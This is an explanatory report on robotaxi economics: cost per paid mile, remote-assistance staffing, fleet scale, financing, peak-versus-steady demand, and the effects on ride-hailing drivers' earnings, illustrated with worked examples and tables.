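# Replacing drivers in ride-hailing: effects of robotaxis on costs, matching, safety and drivers' livelihoods

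## How ride-hailing works with and without a driver

Ride-hailing means booking a single car journey through a phone app. The rider enters a destination, the app quotes a price, and a company finds a car nearby. Uber and Lyft in the United States and Didi in China built the business by signing up people who drove their own cars. These driver platforms match riders with drivers and keep part of the fare. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, counts more than 28 billion trips on the three platforms in 2024, including deliveries. Even so, ride-hailing made up only 0.4% of all trips people took in the US in 2022.

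A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver inside. Companies in the US and China now run thousands of them, in some cities through the same apps that dispatch human drivers. The driver accounts for over half the cost of an ordinary taxi service, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's yearly review of electric cars. But drivers also bring cars that the platform doesn't have to buy, and they decide when and where it is worth driving. A robotaxi company has to find another way to get cars and decide when and where to run them, and drivers stand to lose income when it does.

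### A trip with a driver

In a hypothetical example, a rider requests a six-mile trip and the app quotes $20. The platform offers the trip to a driver a few minutes away, who accepts it or leaves it for another driver. The driver who takes it drives to the pickup, may load a suitcase into the boot, and takes the rider to the destination. The platform charges the rider $20, passes $14 to the driver and keeps $6.

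The $6 is the platform's commission. The platform fee rate, often called the take rate in the industry, is the share of the rider's payment that the platform keeps, here 30%. The difference between the amount and the rate matters for proposals to cap commissions. Hall notes that such a cap must be in dollars, because a platform under a percentage cap could still collect more by raising fares.

Out of the $14 the driver has to run a car. The driver pays for fuel, repairs and depreciation (the value a car loses with age and mileage) and insures the car, although US platforms add liability cover while a trip is under way. The car also travels further than the six miles the rider pays for. Say the driver covers three miles to reach the pickup and one more looking for a good place to wait. Those four are empty miles, meaning miles driven without a passenger while waiting, repositioning or going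 to a pickup. At 40 cents a mile over all ten miles, the car costs $4 and the trip leaves $10. If the whole cycle takes half an hour, the driver's gross hourly pay is $28, and $20 of it remains after car costs:

*net hourly pay = (trips per hour × payment per trip) − (car cost per mile × all miles driven per hour)*

A driver who cruises longer between trips gets paid for fewer trips and spends more on miles driven without a passenger.

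Drivers decide for themselves when to work, so the number of cars follows pay and demand. This is known as flexible supply. When requests exceed the available cars, the platform raises fares and drivers' pay, which brings more drivers out. When pay is poor, they stay at home or switch to a rival app, since drivers typically work for more than one. *Shared Roadways*, a paper by Truslow and Higgins for the Eno Center for Transportation, a US research organisation, treats this flexibility as a large advantage for driver platforms. It is cheap for the platform because drivers bear most of the cost of their idle time.

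### The same trip by robotaxi

The first few minutes may look much the same to the rider with or without a driver, as the app quotes a price and a car arrives. But a robotaxi has to stay inside a fixed service area because the company must map the streets before its cars can use them. Human drivers don't have to wait for this mapping, so they can follow demand into a new suburb the same evening.

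In a robotaxi, software does the driving. When the car meets a situation it cannot resolve, it slows or stops and remote staff help it. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing that cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, although rides had fallen and mileage had risen. So the need for remote assistance seems to grow with the distance the cars drive, whether or not they carry passengers.

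| Task | On a driver platform | In a robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, braking, watching the road | Driver | Software |
| Deciding when and where to work | Driver | Fleet operator |
| Accepting or refusing a trip | Driver | Dispatch software |
| Buying the car, bearing depreciation | Driver | Robotaxi firm, platform or partner |
| Fuel or charging, cleaning, repairs | Driver | Depot and maintenance staff |
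| Luggage, local advice, help to the door | Driver, if willing | Usually nobody |
| Getting out of a blocked or confusing street | Driver | Remote assistance, then a road crew |
| Mapping the area in advance | Not a separate job for each service area | Robotaxi firm's mapping staff |

When cars rely on a shared system instead of drivers, one fault can strand many of them at once, whereas a driver's engine failure stops only one car. On the evening of 31 March 2026, a cloud system failed at Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, and a number of its cars stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) relays one passenger's account that the emergency button in the car kept cutting off the call and that customer service answered only after more than 20 attempts by phone. The staff who had taken over the driver's job of handling problems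 evidently could not keep up.

The supply of cars is also less flexible without drivers. A robotaxi company owns or leases a fixed fleet, so raising the price on a busy evening makes some riders give up or wait but brings out no extra cars. Truslow and Higgins argue that such a company will not buy enough cars for the busiest hour, because the surplus would stand idle for the rest of the day. They conclude that robotaxis should serve the steady part of demand and human drivers the peaks, on one platform. Lyft, which would benefit from that conclusion, paid for the research, though the Eno Center kept editorial control. The first half of the argument holds regardless, because a company has to pay for its cars even when they are idle but does not pay drivers when they are off work.

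### Who owns the cars and who finds the riders

In San Francisco, Waymo runs its own fleet and riders book through its app, so no separate ride-hailing platform takes a share of the fare. But Waymo must raise all the money for the cars and attract every rider itself, and it loses money on each car that sits unused. Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo secured $5 billion in debt financing in September 2026 to pay for expansion.

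In Austin and Atlanta, someone who requests a ride in the Uber app may get a Waymo robotaxi or a car with a human driver. Because the fleet is mixed, Uber needs a rule for which kind of car gets a request first (dispatch priority). Through this kind of partnership, a new robotaxi company can reach an established app's riders without building its own app business. The IEA describes Uber as not yet offering commercial robotaxi service, which is hard to reconcile with the service in Austin and Atlanta unless those rides are counted as Waymo's alone.

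In the third arrangement, the robotaxi developer's partners pay for the cars. Pony AI, a Chinese developer, sells cars to partners who put them into service, then collects a technology licence fee for as long as each car runs. *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (杨, 2026) describes a plan with Uber for more than 2,000 cars in five European cities, and more than 4,000 cars that Uber and other partners have committed to deploy. "Committed" looks too strong, because Pony AI's filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), describes those 4,000 cars as a pipeline still under negotiation. Pony AI's first European service opened in Zagreb in April 2026, and riders book through Uber or a second app, Verne. Trial rides with nobody at the wheel began there only in September, for invited passengers.

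Partners are already buying cars, though. 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026) reports that Pony AI's product revenue rose 124.5% in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because it delivered robotaxis to fleets it builds jointly with partners. The article also warns that partners whose cars do not get enough rides will have little reason to buy more. Here the partner is the first to bear the risk of an empty car, whereas the driver bears it on a driver platform and Waymo bears it in San Francisco.

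### How large the services are

According to the IEA, the world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in a year to 8,000 cars in around 20 cities in 2025. Three companies alone have since passed that total, with more than 8,500 cars between them, not counting Apollo Go's. Waymo had roughly 4,000 in October 2026, according to Stumpf. Pony AI reported 2,768 at the end of September, and WeRide, another Chinese developer, had more than 1,800 at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网.

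In the US the service is spread over many cities but concentrated in a few. Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, passes on a breakdown by Bloomberg that counts 13 metropolitan areas:

| Area | Waymo cars, around 1 September 2026 |
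|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 |
| Phoenix | over 500 |
| Austin (through Uber) | over 300 |
| Atlanta (through Uber) | over 200 |

San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix hold roughly two-thirds of Waymo's fleet, while Denver and San Antonio have a few dozen cars each. Hubbard calculates from state data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026, a record. He estimates that rides had dipped to 288,000 a week in July and August, which coincided with a halt to freeway driving that lasted until the end of July. Hall notes that in May 2025 Waymo gave about 250,000 rides a week across all four cities where it then operated.

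These totals are small nationally but can still matter a great deal to drivers in a particular city. Truslow and Higgins estimate that Waymo provided about 20.5% of ride-hailing trips within its San Francisco service area in June 2025, compared with 4% in Austin. Waymo reportedly aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

In China, Apollo Go's peak weekly ride count is a poor guide to its volume in 2026. Baidu reported 3.4 million driverless rides for the service in the last quarter of 2025, with a weekly peak above 300,000. After the Wuhan failure, Apollo Go suspended service across the city on 1 April 2026, and 凤凰网科技 reported it back in three districts on 3 August. Baidu's running total was over 20 million rides in February. By August it had passed 23 million, according to Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Three million rides in about half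 a year averages roughly 120,000 a week, though this is only an estimate because both totals are rounded.

City counts in China are also on the high side. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) puts Apollo Go in 30 cities by October 2026, but that appears to include places such as London and Hong Kong, where Apollo Go was still testing. Pony AI expects to have 3,500 cars by the end of the year. The IEA cites estimates of between 700,000 and 3 million robotaxis worldwide in 2035. It expects them to remain a small fraction of all taxis and ride-hailing cars, with most of them in 40 to 80 cities.

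### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction places on someone who took no part in it. When a rider books a robotaxi, the driver who would otherwise have had the trip loses income. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a loss or gain that reaches third parties through changed prices or demand. Drivers can end up with lower pay for each trip or fewer trips in an evening, and their earnings can then fall short of their car loan instalments, which stay the same each month.

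Direct externalities affect people other than through prices. For example, a car on its way to a pickup takes up road space and slows the bus behind it, and a car that crashes may injure a pedestrian. Human-driven ride-hailing also has these effects, but their size and direction are disputed. Hall cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in which estimates of ride-hailing's effect on travel times ranged from a 4.5% decrease to a 29% increase, and the average effects on congestion and deaths were close to zero. Another study that Hall cites used much finer local data and found that ride-hailing reduced US traffic deaths by 5.2% in the areas where it operates. Replacing the driver could increase or decrease any of these effects.

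Economists who judge total welfare, the sum of everyone's gains and losses, treat the two kinds differently. If competition from robotaxis pushes the fare for the $20 trip down to $18 and the platform still keeps $6, the driver gets $12 instead of $14. The rider gains the $2 that the driver loses, and the ten-mile trip still takes half an hour and uses the same fuel, so total welfare doesn't change. If extra traffic instead adds five minutes to the trip, the rider and the driver each lose five minutes that nobody gains, so total welfare falls. This is why economists will often support a charge on congestion but rarely one on competition as such.

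A driver who loses the trip altogether loses $14 in pay but saves $4 in car costs and half an hour of work. The net loss is $2 if the driver can do something else worth $8 in that time, and $10 if the driver has nothing else to do. Hall reports that the supply of drivers is highly elastic, meaning that small changes in pay move many people into or out of the work. This suggests that quite a few drivers would lose closer to $2. Someone who bought a car for the job and drives full time would probably lose more.

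The robotaxi may well provide the trip with less labour and fuel than the driver did, in which case the total of gains and losses rises even though the driver loses $10. The usual defence of adding them together is that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but the driver has less money unless someone actually pays. The total also gives every dollar equal weight, though $10 may matter more to a driver behind on the rent than to the riders who share the saving. Others' gains cancel out the driver's loss only under conditions that ride-hailing may not meet. Drivers cannot buy insurance against a new competitor, and where a platform has market power, fares do not track costs, so a shift in demand can raise or lower the total as well as redistribute money.

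People who drive for a living risk crashes and assaults, sit for long hours, and wait without pay. These burdens are part of the job, so they are not externalities of robotaxis. A robotaxi spares a driver from them by taking away the work. That may be a relief for a driver with a decent alternative. A driver without one is safer but poorer, and had already chosen to accept the danger for the money.

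## Cost estimates: what replaces the driver's pay and the driver's car

A robotaxi firm saves the driver's pay, but it has to pay for the car and for other people to do some of the driver's work. How much of the saving is left depends mostly on how many paid miles (miles with a paying passenger aboard) each car covers in a year.

### What a human-driven mile costs

The hypothetical $20 trip carried the rider six miles, so the fare was $3.33 per paid mile. The platform kept $1.00 of that and $0.67 covered the cost of the car, which left $1.67 for the driver's time. If a company could remove the driver without paying for a replacement, the ride would cost half as much.

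Published estimates start from different prices. *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), a study of how a city might combine buses and taxis, uses $3 for each mile a taxi drives. Of that, $1.39 appears to be the driver's wage, $0.82 covers owning and running a new car, and the rest is regulatory costs. Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* puts the average US ride-hailing trip at more than $2 a mile. Quartz reports a median of $3.25 from S&P Global, a financial data company.

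These figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the taxi's $3 applies to empty miles too, while a fare applies only to paid ones. What a percentage saving from robotaxis means in dollars depends on the price of an ordinary ride. A saving of 60% means a price of about $0.80 a mile if the ordinary ride costs $2, and $1.30 if it costs $3.25.

*Regulating TNCs* (2019) compares annual costs instead (a TNC, or transportation network company, is the American legal term for a driver platform). Under New York City's pay rule, a driver with a car cost $27.86 an hour, or about $55,000 for 2,000 hours. The paper concludes that a robotaxi would have to cost less than $55,000 a year to be as profitable as a driver. Drive.ai, a start-up at the time, charged $14,000 a month for each car, or $168,000 a year, about three times that limit. The limit assumes that the robotaxi works the same hours as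 a driver. A car on the road for 5,000 hours a year would do the work of two and a half drivers and could cost up to $139,000, which is still less than Drive.ai charged.

### The people who take over the driver's work

Older cost studies often set the labour cost of a robotaxi at zero. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), in *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, checked that assumption by riding in robotaxis 11 times in summer 2022 and interviewing 13 people who knew how the services ran. They found several jobs that a platform with human drivers doesn't have to fill. Besides cleaning and refuelling, depot staff start up the software and download the data each car has collected. Field agents talk to the police after a crash, and remote staff answer riders' questions. Some firms also kept human dispatchers, who made sure enough cars were out and spread across the service area.

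A driver does most of this without separate pay. Kaplan and her co-authors concluded that robotaxi companies look more like old taxi companies than like Uber, because they need both capital and staff. Automation could shrink the depot staff too. One interviewee described cars that would drive themselves to the charger and through the car wash at night, but the equipment for that also costs money. A follow-up paper, *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026), describes the change as a rebundling, in which the driver's tasks become parts of several other people's jobs.

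In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), from the same group at George Washington University, then built one cost model for a traditional taxi service and another for a robotaxi service, each adding up the service's component costs. Their inputs came from rides in commercial robotaxis, 27 interviews with experts on operations and regulation, and company and government documents. Nurullaeva also collected data from existing taxi companies for the taxi model, according to George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024). According to Kaplan's dissertation, *AI Behind the Wheel*, the group thought this work was necessary because earlier estimates were imprecise about the costs of the technology and the remaining labour, and a firm gains from automating a task only if the technology costs less than the labour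 it saves.

The robotaxi service had lower estimated operating costs than the taxi service, although labour was still a significant part of them. If work moved from taxis to robotaxis, the number of frontline jobs would fall by 57% to 76%, and the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. Whether robotaxis could compete depended most on yearly mileage and utilisation (the share of a car's available time spent carrying passengers). The number of cars per worker also mattered a lot when it was low, but the firm reached most of its economies of scale fairly quickly.

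The job figures allow a rough estimate of the saving. Between 24 and 43 of every 100 frontline jobs would remain. If the $1.39 wage in the $3 taxi mile shrank in the same proportion, $0.33 to $0.60 would remain, and the mile would cost 26% to 35% less. The better pay in the new jobs would reduce this saving. The estimate also assumes that the car costs the same per mile, but a robotaxi could cost more or less, because it is more expensive to buy but can drive further in a year.

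### The cost of a paid mile

Riders only pay for the miles they travel, so those miles have to cover everything else:

*cost per paid mile = (yearly fixed cost per car / paid miles per year) + (running cost per mile / share of miles that are paid)*

The first part contains costs that the firm bears even if the car stays parked. The second contains costs that arise on every mile, with or without a passenger. A $100,000 car that the firm writes off over five years loses $20,000 in value a year. If the car drives 60,000 miles a year and 54% of them are paid, that loss comes to $0.62 for each of its 32,400 paid miles. If it drives 40,000 miles with the same share of paid miles, the loss is $0.93 per paid mile.

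The price and the mileage are plausible. CoMotion's *If Robotaxis Get This Cheap, Why Own a Car?* reports that Tesla spends about $60,000 on hardware per robotaxi, while other companies have been spending six figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that its fleet of 3,000 cars was driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026, or about 69,000 miles per car per year. The 54% is an assumption, but it is consistent with Streetsblog SF's *Why Robot Driverless Taxis Spend as Much Time Without Passengers* (2026), which found that California's robotaxis run empty about as much as ordinary taxis.

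The example below adds the other costs. The insurance figure is Goldman Sachs's estimate for 2025, which is assumed to apply to every mile driven. The remote assistance figure uses Waymo's staffing and an illustrative cost of $40 an hour per agent. The depot and charging figures are illustrative.

| Cost | Amount | Per paid mile at 60,000 miles a year | Per paid mile at 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
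| Car and sensors | $20,000 a year | $0.62 | $0.93 |
| Remote assistance | $8,150 a year | $0.25 | $0.38 |
| Depot, cleaning, field crews, map upkeep | $15,000 a year | $0.46 | $0.69 |
| Insurance | $0.50 a mile | $0.93 | $0.93 |
| Charging, tyres, repairs | $0.20 a mile | $0.37 | $0.37 |
| Total | | $2.63 | $3.29 |

At 60,000 miles, the robotaxi costs less than the $3.33 fare for the human-driven trip but more than the $2.33 a mile that the platform pays its driver. At 40,000 miles, it costs almost as much as the human-driven trip. The table leaves out software development, mapping new cities, the app, head office, profit and interest. At 8% on an average of $50,000 still owed, interest would add another 12 cents per paid mile.

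Insurance is the largest item, ahead of even the car, but it may not remain so. Goldman Sachs expects the cost of insurance to fall to about 23 cents a mile by 2040, and if robotaxis crash less often, insurers will have good reason to charge less for them.

As in Kaplan and her co-authors' work, the paid share of miles matters most in this example. If the firm paid $60,000 for the car instead of $100,000, the total would fall from $2.63 to $2.38. If it kept the $100,000 car but raised the paid share of its miles from 54% to 70%, the total would fall to $2.03. An empty mile is expensive because the firm pays for insurance, electricity and tyres and also uses up a mile that could have earned a fare.

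### How many cars each remote agent can cover

Waymo's remote agents don't watch the cars between requests for help, so one agent can cover many cars. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. At $40 an hour that is about $350,000, which the firm spreads over the cars that the post covers. Holding everything else in the worked example constant at 60,000 miles gives:

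| Cars per agent on duty | Remote assistance per paid mile | Total per paid mile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.60 | $5.98 |
| 10 | $1.08 | $3.46 |
| 35 | $0.31 | $2.69 |
| 43 | $0.25 | $2.63 |

With three cars per agent, the robotaxi costs far more than a driver. Going from three cars per agent to ten saves about $2.50 a mile, whereas going from 35 to 43 saves only 6 cents. Kaplan and her co-authors describe the same pattern, in which costs are high for a firm with few cars per worker, but further growth saves little once the firm has reached a moderate size.

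Goldman Sachs put the actual ratio of cars to agents at three in 2025, and expected it to reach ten in 2030 and 35 in 2040. By February 2026, Waymo already had 43 cars per agent on duty. Part of the gap may arise because Waymo's figure counts only the agents on duty, not all those employed. If each agent works 2,000 hours a year, filling 70 posts around the clock takes about 307 people, which works out to roughly ten cars per employee. Even by that count, Waymo had reached the 2030 forecast four years early.

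Where the agents live also affects the cost. About half of Waymo's are in the Philippines, and no other US robotaxi company in a senator's inquiry used overseas staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If the agents in the Philippines cost $10 an hour instead of $40 (again an illustrative figure), the cost of remote assistance would fall from 25 to 16 cents per paid mile. A law requiring the staff to be in the US would therefore make little difference to the fare.

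Remote oversight once looked like the main obstacle. In an MIT paper, Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez estimated that a robotaxi in San Francisco would cost between $1.58 and $6.01 a mile. According to The Drive's *MIT Paper Tackles the Challenging Economics of Autonomous Taxis*, they allowed $211,662 a year for remote oversight but only $15,000 for the car, which they admitted was unrealistically low. In practice, the cars have cost several times as much, and each remote worker covers far more of them than the paper assumed. Nunes and Hernandez also worried that taxis carry passengers only about half the time, and robotaxis still have this problem.

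### Raising pay or buying cars

Suppose a city has 600 drivers at work on a weekday afternoon, earning $28 an hour before car costs, and needs 1,000 for the evening. The platform might have to raise pay to $36 to bring out the other 400, and it would have to pay that rate to the 600 already working too. Its hourly bill would go from $16,800 to $36,000, so each extra driver would cost it $48 an hour. But the platform spends nothing in advance, and the extra cost ends when the evening rush does.

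A robotaxi firm that wanted the same 400 cars would first have to spend $40 million, at $100,000 per car. Tunay Tunca, a business professor at the University of Maryland who has studied this competition, told WTOP that Uber and Lyft can expand by adjusting their commission, with almost no money of their own at risk. A platform gives up some revenue when it lowers its commission, but if the riders don't come, it can raise the commission again the next day, whereas the robotaxi firm can sell cars, presumably at a loss.

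Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced $16 billion of new investment in February, at a valuation of $126 billion. Most of it seems to have come from Waymo's parent company, Alphabet. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) repeats its earlier report that Alphabet would supply $13 billion. If so, outside investors put in only about $3 billion, which makes the round weaker evidence of investors' confidence in Waymo than its size suggests.

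The $5 billion loan is a different sort of test, because lenders expect repayment whether or not the business succeeds. The investment firms PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street led the loan, which was Waymo's first debt financing (Browning, 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*). Waymo had earlier sought only $2 billion to $3 billion. Even that would be among the largest loans on record to a company with negative EBITDA, meaning one that loses money before interest, tax and depreciation, a source told Octus (*Waymo Seeking Up to $3B From Private Lenders to Fuel Growth*). So Waymo's rides were not yet covering its operating costs, even before counting the cost of the cars. Some of that loss must come from development and expansion, and a mature service might avoid that part.

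Dimauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that part of the loan will pay for Waymo's planned growth to 20,000 cars. At $100,000 each, the extra 16,000 cars would cost $1.6 billion, or less than a third of the loan. Expansion evidently requires more than cars, since the firm also needs depots and chargers, staff in each new city, and enough cash to cover its expenses until a new fleet is busy.

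Factory capacity can also go unused. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox opened a plant in California in 2025 that can build more than 10,000 cars a year. Its cars have no steering wheel or pedals, and US safety exemptions allowed a company only 2,500 such cars a year, according to S&P Global Mobility's *Autonomous ride hailing grows key US markets* (2025).

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi developer, in 2016. According to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019), GM invested because it expected the cost of ride-hailing to fall from around $3 a mile to around $1 without a driver, at which point it thought almost everyone would travel that way. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. GM stopped funding the service in December 2024, citing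 increasing competition and the time and money that Cruise would still need to grow.

GM had by then spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Cruise had only about 950 cars when it recalled its fleet in November 2023, and at $100,000 each they would have cost about $95 million. Most of the money must therefore have gone on engineering and operations, which have no second-hand market. GM kept some of the value by moving Cruise's engineers to driver assistance for its ordinary cars. A driver who gives up ride-hailing can sell the car or drive it to another job, and the platform has nothing to write off.

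### Steady demand and the evening peak

Demand for rides rises during commutes, on weekend nights and in bad weather. A car that a firm buys only for those hours stands idle for the rest of the week, and the worked example gives an idea of how busy it would have to be to beat a driver. The car and its share of the depot cost $35,000 a year regardless of use. Driving 20 miles an hour, it costs about another $15 an hour for insurance, electricity, repairs and remote assistance. A driver who covers the same distance costs the platform $28 an hour. The robotaxi is cheaper if it works more than a certain number of hours:

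*hours needed per year = yearly fixed cost per car / (hourly cost of a driver − hourly running cost of a robotaxi)*

That is $35,000 divided by $13, or about 2,700 hours a year, a little over seven hours a day. A car serving the steady part of demand can work that much, but the 400 extra cars for the weekday evening would work for perhaps three hours a day, or 750 hours a year. Each would cost about $62 an hour, compared with $48 for an extra driver at the higher evening rate.

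So a platform with both robotaxis and drivers would use robotaxis for the steady demand and drivers for the peaks, as Truslow and Higgins recommend. They compare robotaxis to baseload power plants, which run all day while other plants cover the peaks. They also report that Waymo's fares in San Francisco rise more at rush hour than Uber's or Lyft's. This is consistent with Waymo being unable to add cars for the evening.

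How long this division of work would last depends on the price of the car. At $100,000, a car used only in the evening costs more than a driver. Below about $49,000, on the same assumptions, it would cost less, and the firm would do better to own evening cars and leave them idle for the rest of the day. Tesla's reported $60,000 is already not far above that. Several things could make evening cars worth owning at a higher price. They need some idle hours anyway for charging and cleaning. Because they drive less, they may also last longer than five years, though their computers and sensors may be out of date before they wear out. They could also deliver parcels or meals when they would otherwise be idle, and Waymo has begun a delivery programme with DoorDash, a food delivery company.

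Truslow and Higgins expect mixed fleets to last rather than give way to full automation. The arithmetic supports them at 2025 and 2026 car prices, but it doesn't show that drivers will always keep the peak-hour work. It also depends on 400 people being willing to work only evenings. If robotaxis took the rest of the day's work, drivers who depend on a full day's income might leave, and the platform would then have to pay the remaining drivers more.

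### Drivers' cars are capital too

Driver platforms appear to need much less capital than robotaxi firms partly because the drivers buy the cars, which keeps that expense off the platform's books. *Sustainability Analysis Framework for On-Demand Public Transit Systems* (2023), a Canadian study, sets the capital cost of trips in private cars to zero because the drivers own the vehicles. It then counts the full price of each trip, including the booking fee and the charges for time and distance. Zero is correct for the transit agency's budget, but drivers eventually have to replace their cars, and they pay for the replacements out of those charges.

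A robotaxi that covers 60,000 miles a year does the work of two full-time drivers who cover 30,000 each. If the robotaxi costs $100,000 and each driver's car costs $35,000, the robotaxi costs $30,000 more than the two cars it replaces. The difference would be $100,000 if the drivers' cars were left out. In *The ride-hailing challenges autonomy can't solve*, Gindrat, who ran a company that sold software for managing self-driving fleets, cites a Bloomberg estimate that such fleets would need an initial outlay of $306 billion. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how much drivers have already spent on the cars the fleets would replace.

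Drivers' cars have one economic advantage at peak hours. Many people who drive a few hours a week already own a car for personal use, and it would otherwise be parked. Using it for an evening requires fuel and some wear but hardly any new capital, which a robotaxi bought to serve the evening peak can't match. The advantage disappears for someone who took out a loan to drive full time. Like Waymo, that driver has invested in a vehicle to carry passengers, but on a much smaller scale and without Alphabet's financial backing.

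Private owners might also pay for robotaxis. *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026) considers a market in which people buy autonomous cars and rent them out when they don't need them. It cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2026 that Tesla had begun selling its Cybercab, a car built as a robotaxi, to "select" customers. CoMotion thinks it far-fetched that every Tesla owner will become a robotaxi operator. If private owners did supply the cars, the company would not have to buy them, and the owners would bear the loss on idle cars, as drivers do now. The owners would need more money than today's drivers but would not have to spend time driving.

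### Can a ride be 60% cheaper?

Quartz reports that S&P Global projects robotaxi rides will be priced more than 60% below the $3.25 a mile of a human-driven ride, or under $1.30. Quartz does not give a date for that price, but S&P expects robotaxis to provide about 10% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 and to match human drivers' share around 2041.

At 2025 costs, $1.30 per paid mile is not achievable. Goldman Sachs estimates 35 cents a mile for depreciation and 50 cents for insurance. If those figures cover all miles driven and 54% of miles are paid, these two costs alone come to $1.57 per paid mile. If the figures already refer to paid miles, 45 cents of the $1.30 is left for remote assistance, depots, charging and everything else.

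Goldman's forecasts for 2040 are more favourable: 15 cents for depreciation, 23 cents for insurance and 35 cars per remote operator. Putting them into the worked example, and keeping the illustrative depot and charging costs, gives these results:

| Assumptions | Cost per paid mile | Below $3.25 by |
|---|---|---|
| Costs as in the worked example, 54% of miles paid | $2.63 | 19% |
| Same costs, 70% paid | $2.03 | 38% |
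| Goldman Sachs's 2040 costs, 54% paid | $1.85 | 43% |
| Goldman Sachs's 2040 costs, 70% paid | $1.42 | 56% |

Even the last of these is above the target, and it includes no profit. If the firm also halved its depot and field costs, the total would be about $1.25. S&P's projection is therefore possible, but only with all of cheaper cars, cheaper insurance, lower depot and field costs, and much less empty driving. Removing the driver is not enough, because the driver's time was half the fare in the hypothetical trip. A saving of 60% would have to come partly from the car or from what the platform keeps.

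Boston Consulting Group's *Here at Last the Evolution of the Robotaxi* (2026) describes a path to costs close to S&P's figure, as low as 80 cents a kilometre ($1.29 a mile) in the US and half that in China. CoMotion cites a forecast of profitable rides at 50 cents a mile within four to five years. The agreement between S&P and Boston Consulting Group is weaker evidence because GM had already forecast about $1 a mile in 2019.

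Forecasters also disagree about how fast costs will fall. McKinsey's *The road to affordable autonomous mobility*, from 2022, accepted that early robotaxis would cost more than human drivers, but thought the cost per mile could drop by over half between 2025 and 2030, or about 13% a year. Morgan Stanley's *Robotaxis Enter the Fast Lane* expects operating costs to fall by about 20% in three years, or 7% a year. At that rate, costs would be 31% lower after five years. It also expects the industry to move towards break-even by 2028.

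Pony AI reported that its newest robotaxis in Guangzhou, China, became profitable across the city two weeks after their commercial launch, averaging 23 rides a day each. Waymo's figures for February 2026 work out at about 19 rides a day per car. But these are Pony AI's own results, and two weeks is a short time. A profit on one city's fleet may also not cover the cost of developing the software. S&P Global Mobility, which belongs to the same group as the source of the 60% projection, repeats the claim but still considers profitability uncertain until operators are large enough to spread their costs.

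Banks and consultancies have an incentive to be optimistic about robotaxis because they sell services to the industry. Goldman Sachs, for example, arranged the sale of Waymo's $5 billion loan. But not all of Goldman's errors have been optimistic. Its staffing forecast was too cautious, and its forecast of 35,000 US robotaxis in 2030 may also prove too cautious if Waymo has 20,000 by the end of 2027.

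A more serious problem is that the low fares and large revenues in these forecasts are inconsistent. Goldman Sachs expects the 35,000 cars to bring in $7 billion a year, or $200,000 per car. At $1.30 a mile, each car would need about 154,000 paid miles a year to earn that, more than twice a Waymo car's total annual mileage. Goldman must therefore be assuming much higher fares than S&P. Goldman also expects a robotaxi company that runs its own service to keep 40% to 50% of revenue as gross profit within three to five years, so a good part of the savings on drivers would not reach riders.

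The difference between S&P's price and the worked example's $2.63 matters for drivers. Tunca thinks platforms such as Uber and Lyft can hold their position unless robotaxi fares fall to about half of theirs, which he considers unlikely within five to ten years. S&P's price would be well below that threshold, while $2.63 is far above it.

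## Operating records: matching, waiting times and empty miles

In the worked example, raising the share of a robotaxi's miles that are paid saved more than buying a much cheaper car. That share depends largely on matching efficiency, the number of trips a service completes with a given number of cars and requests. An efficient service sends each rider a nearby car and finds the car another passenger soon after the ride ends.

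There is good reason to expect robotaxis to do better than drivers on matching, waiting times and empty miles, because they take every trip the dispatch software assigns, go where it sends them, and don't log off when pay is poor. Waymo has to report its trips and mileage to the state of California, and these records partly show how much these advantages help in practice.

### Why the number of idle cars matters

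Suppose a service has *n* idle cars scattered at random over an area *A*. A circle of radius *r* around a rider contains πr²n/A idle cars on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−πr²n/A). Adding up that chance over every possible radius gives the average distance to the nearest car:

*expected distance to the nearest idle car = ½ × √(area / number of idle cars)*

With 100 idle cars in 25 square miles, the nearest is on average 0.25 miles from a rider in a straight line. On a grid of streets, the drive would be about a quarter longer. The average distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of idle cars, so a service needs four times as many to halve it.

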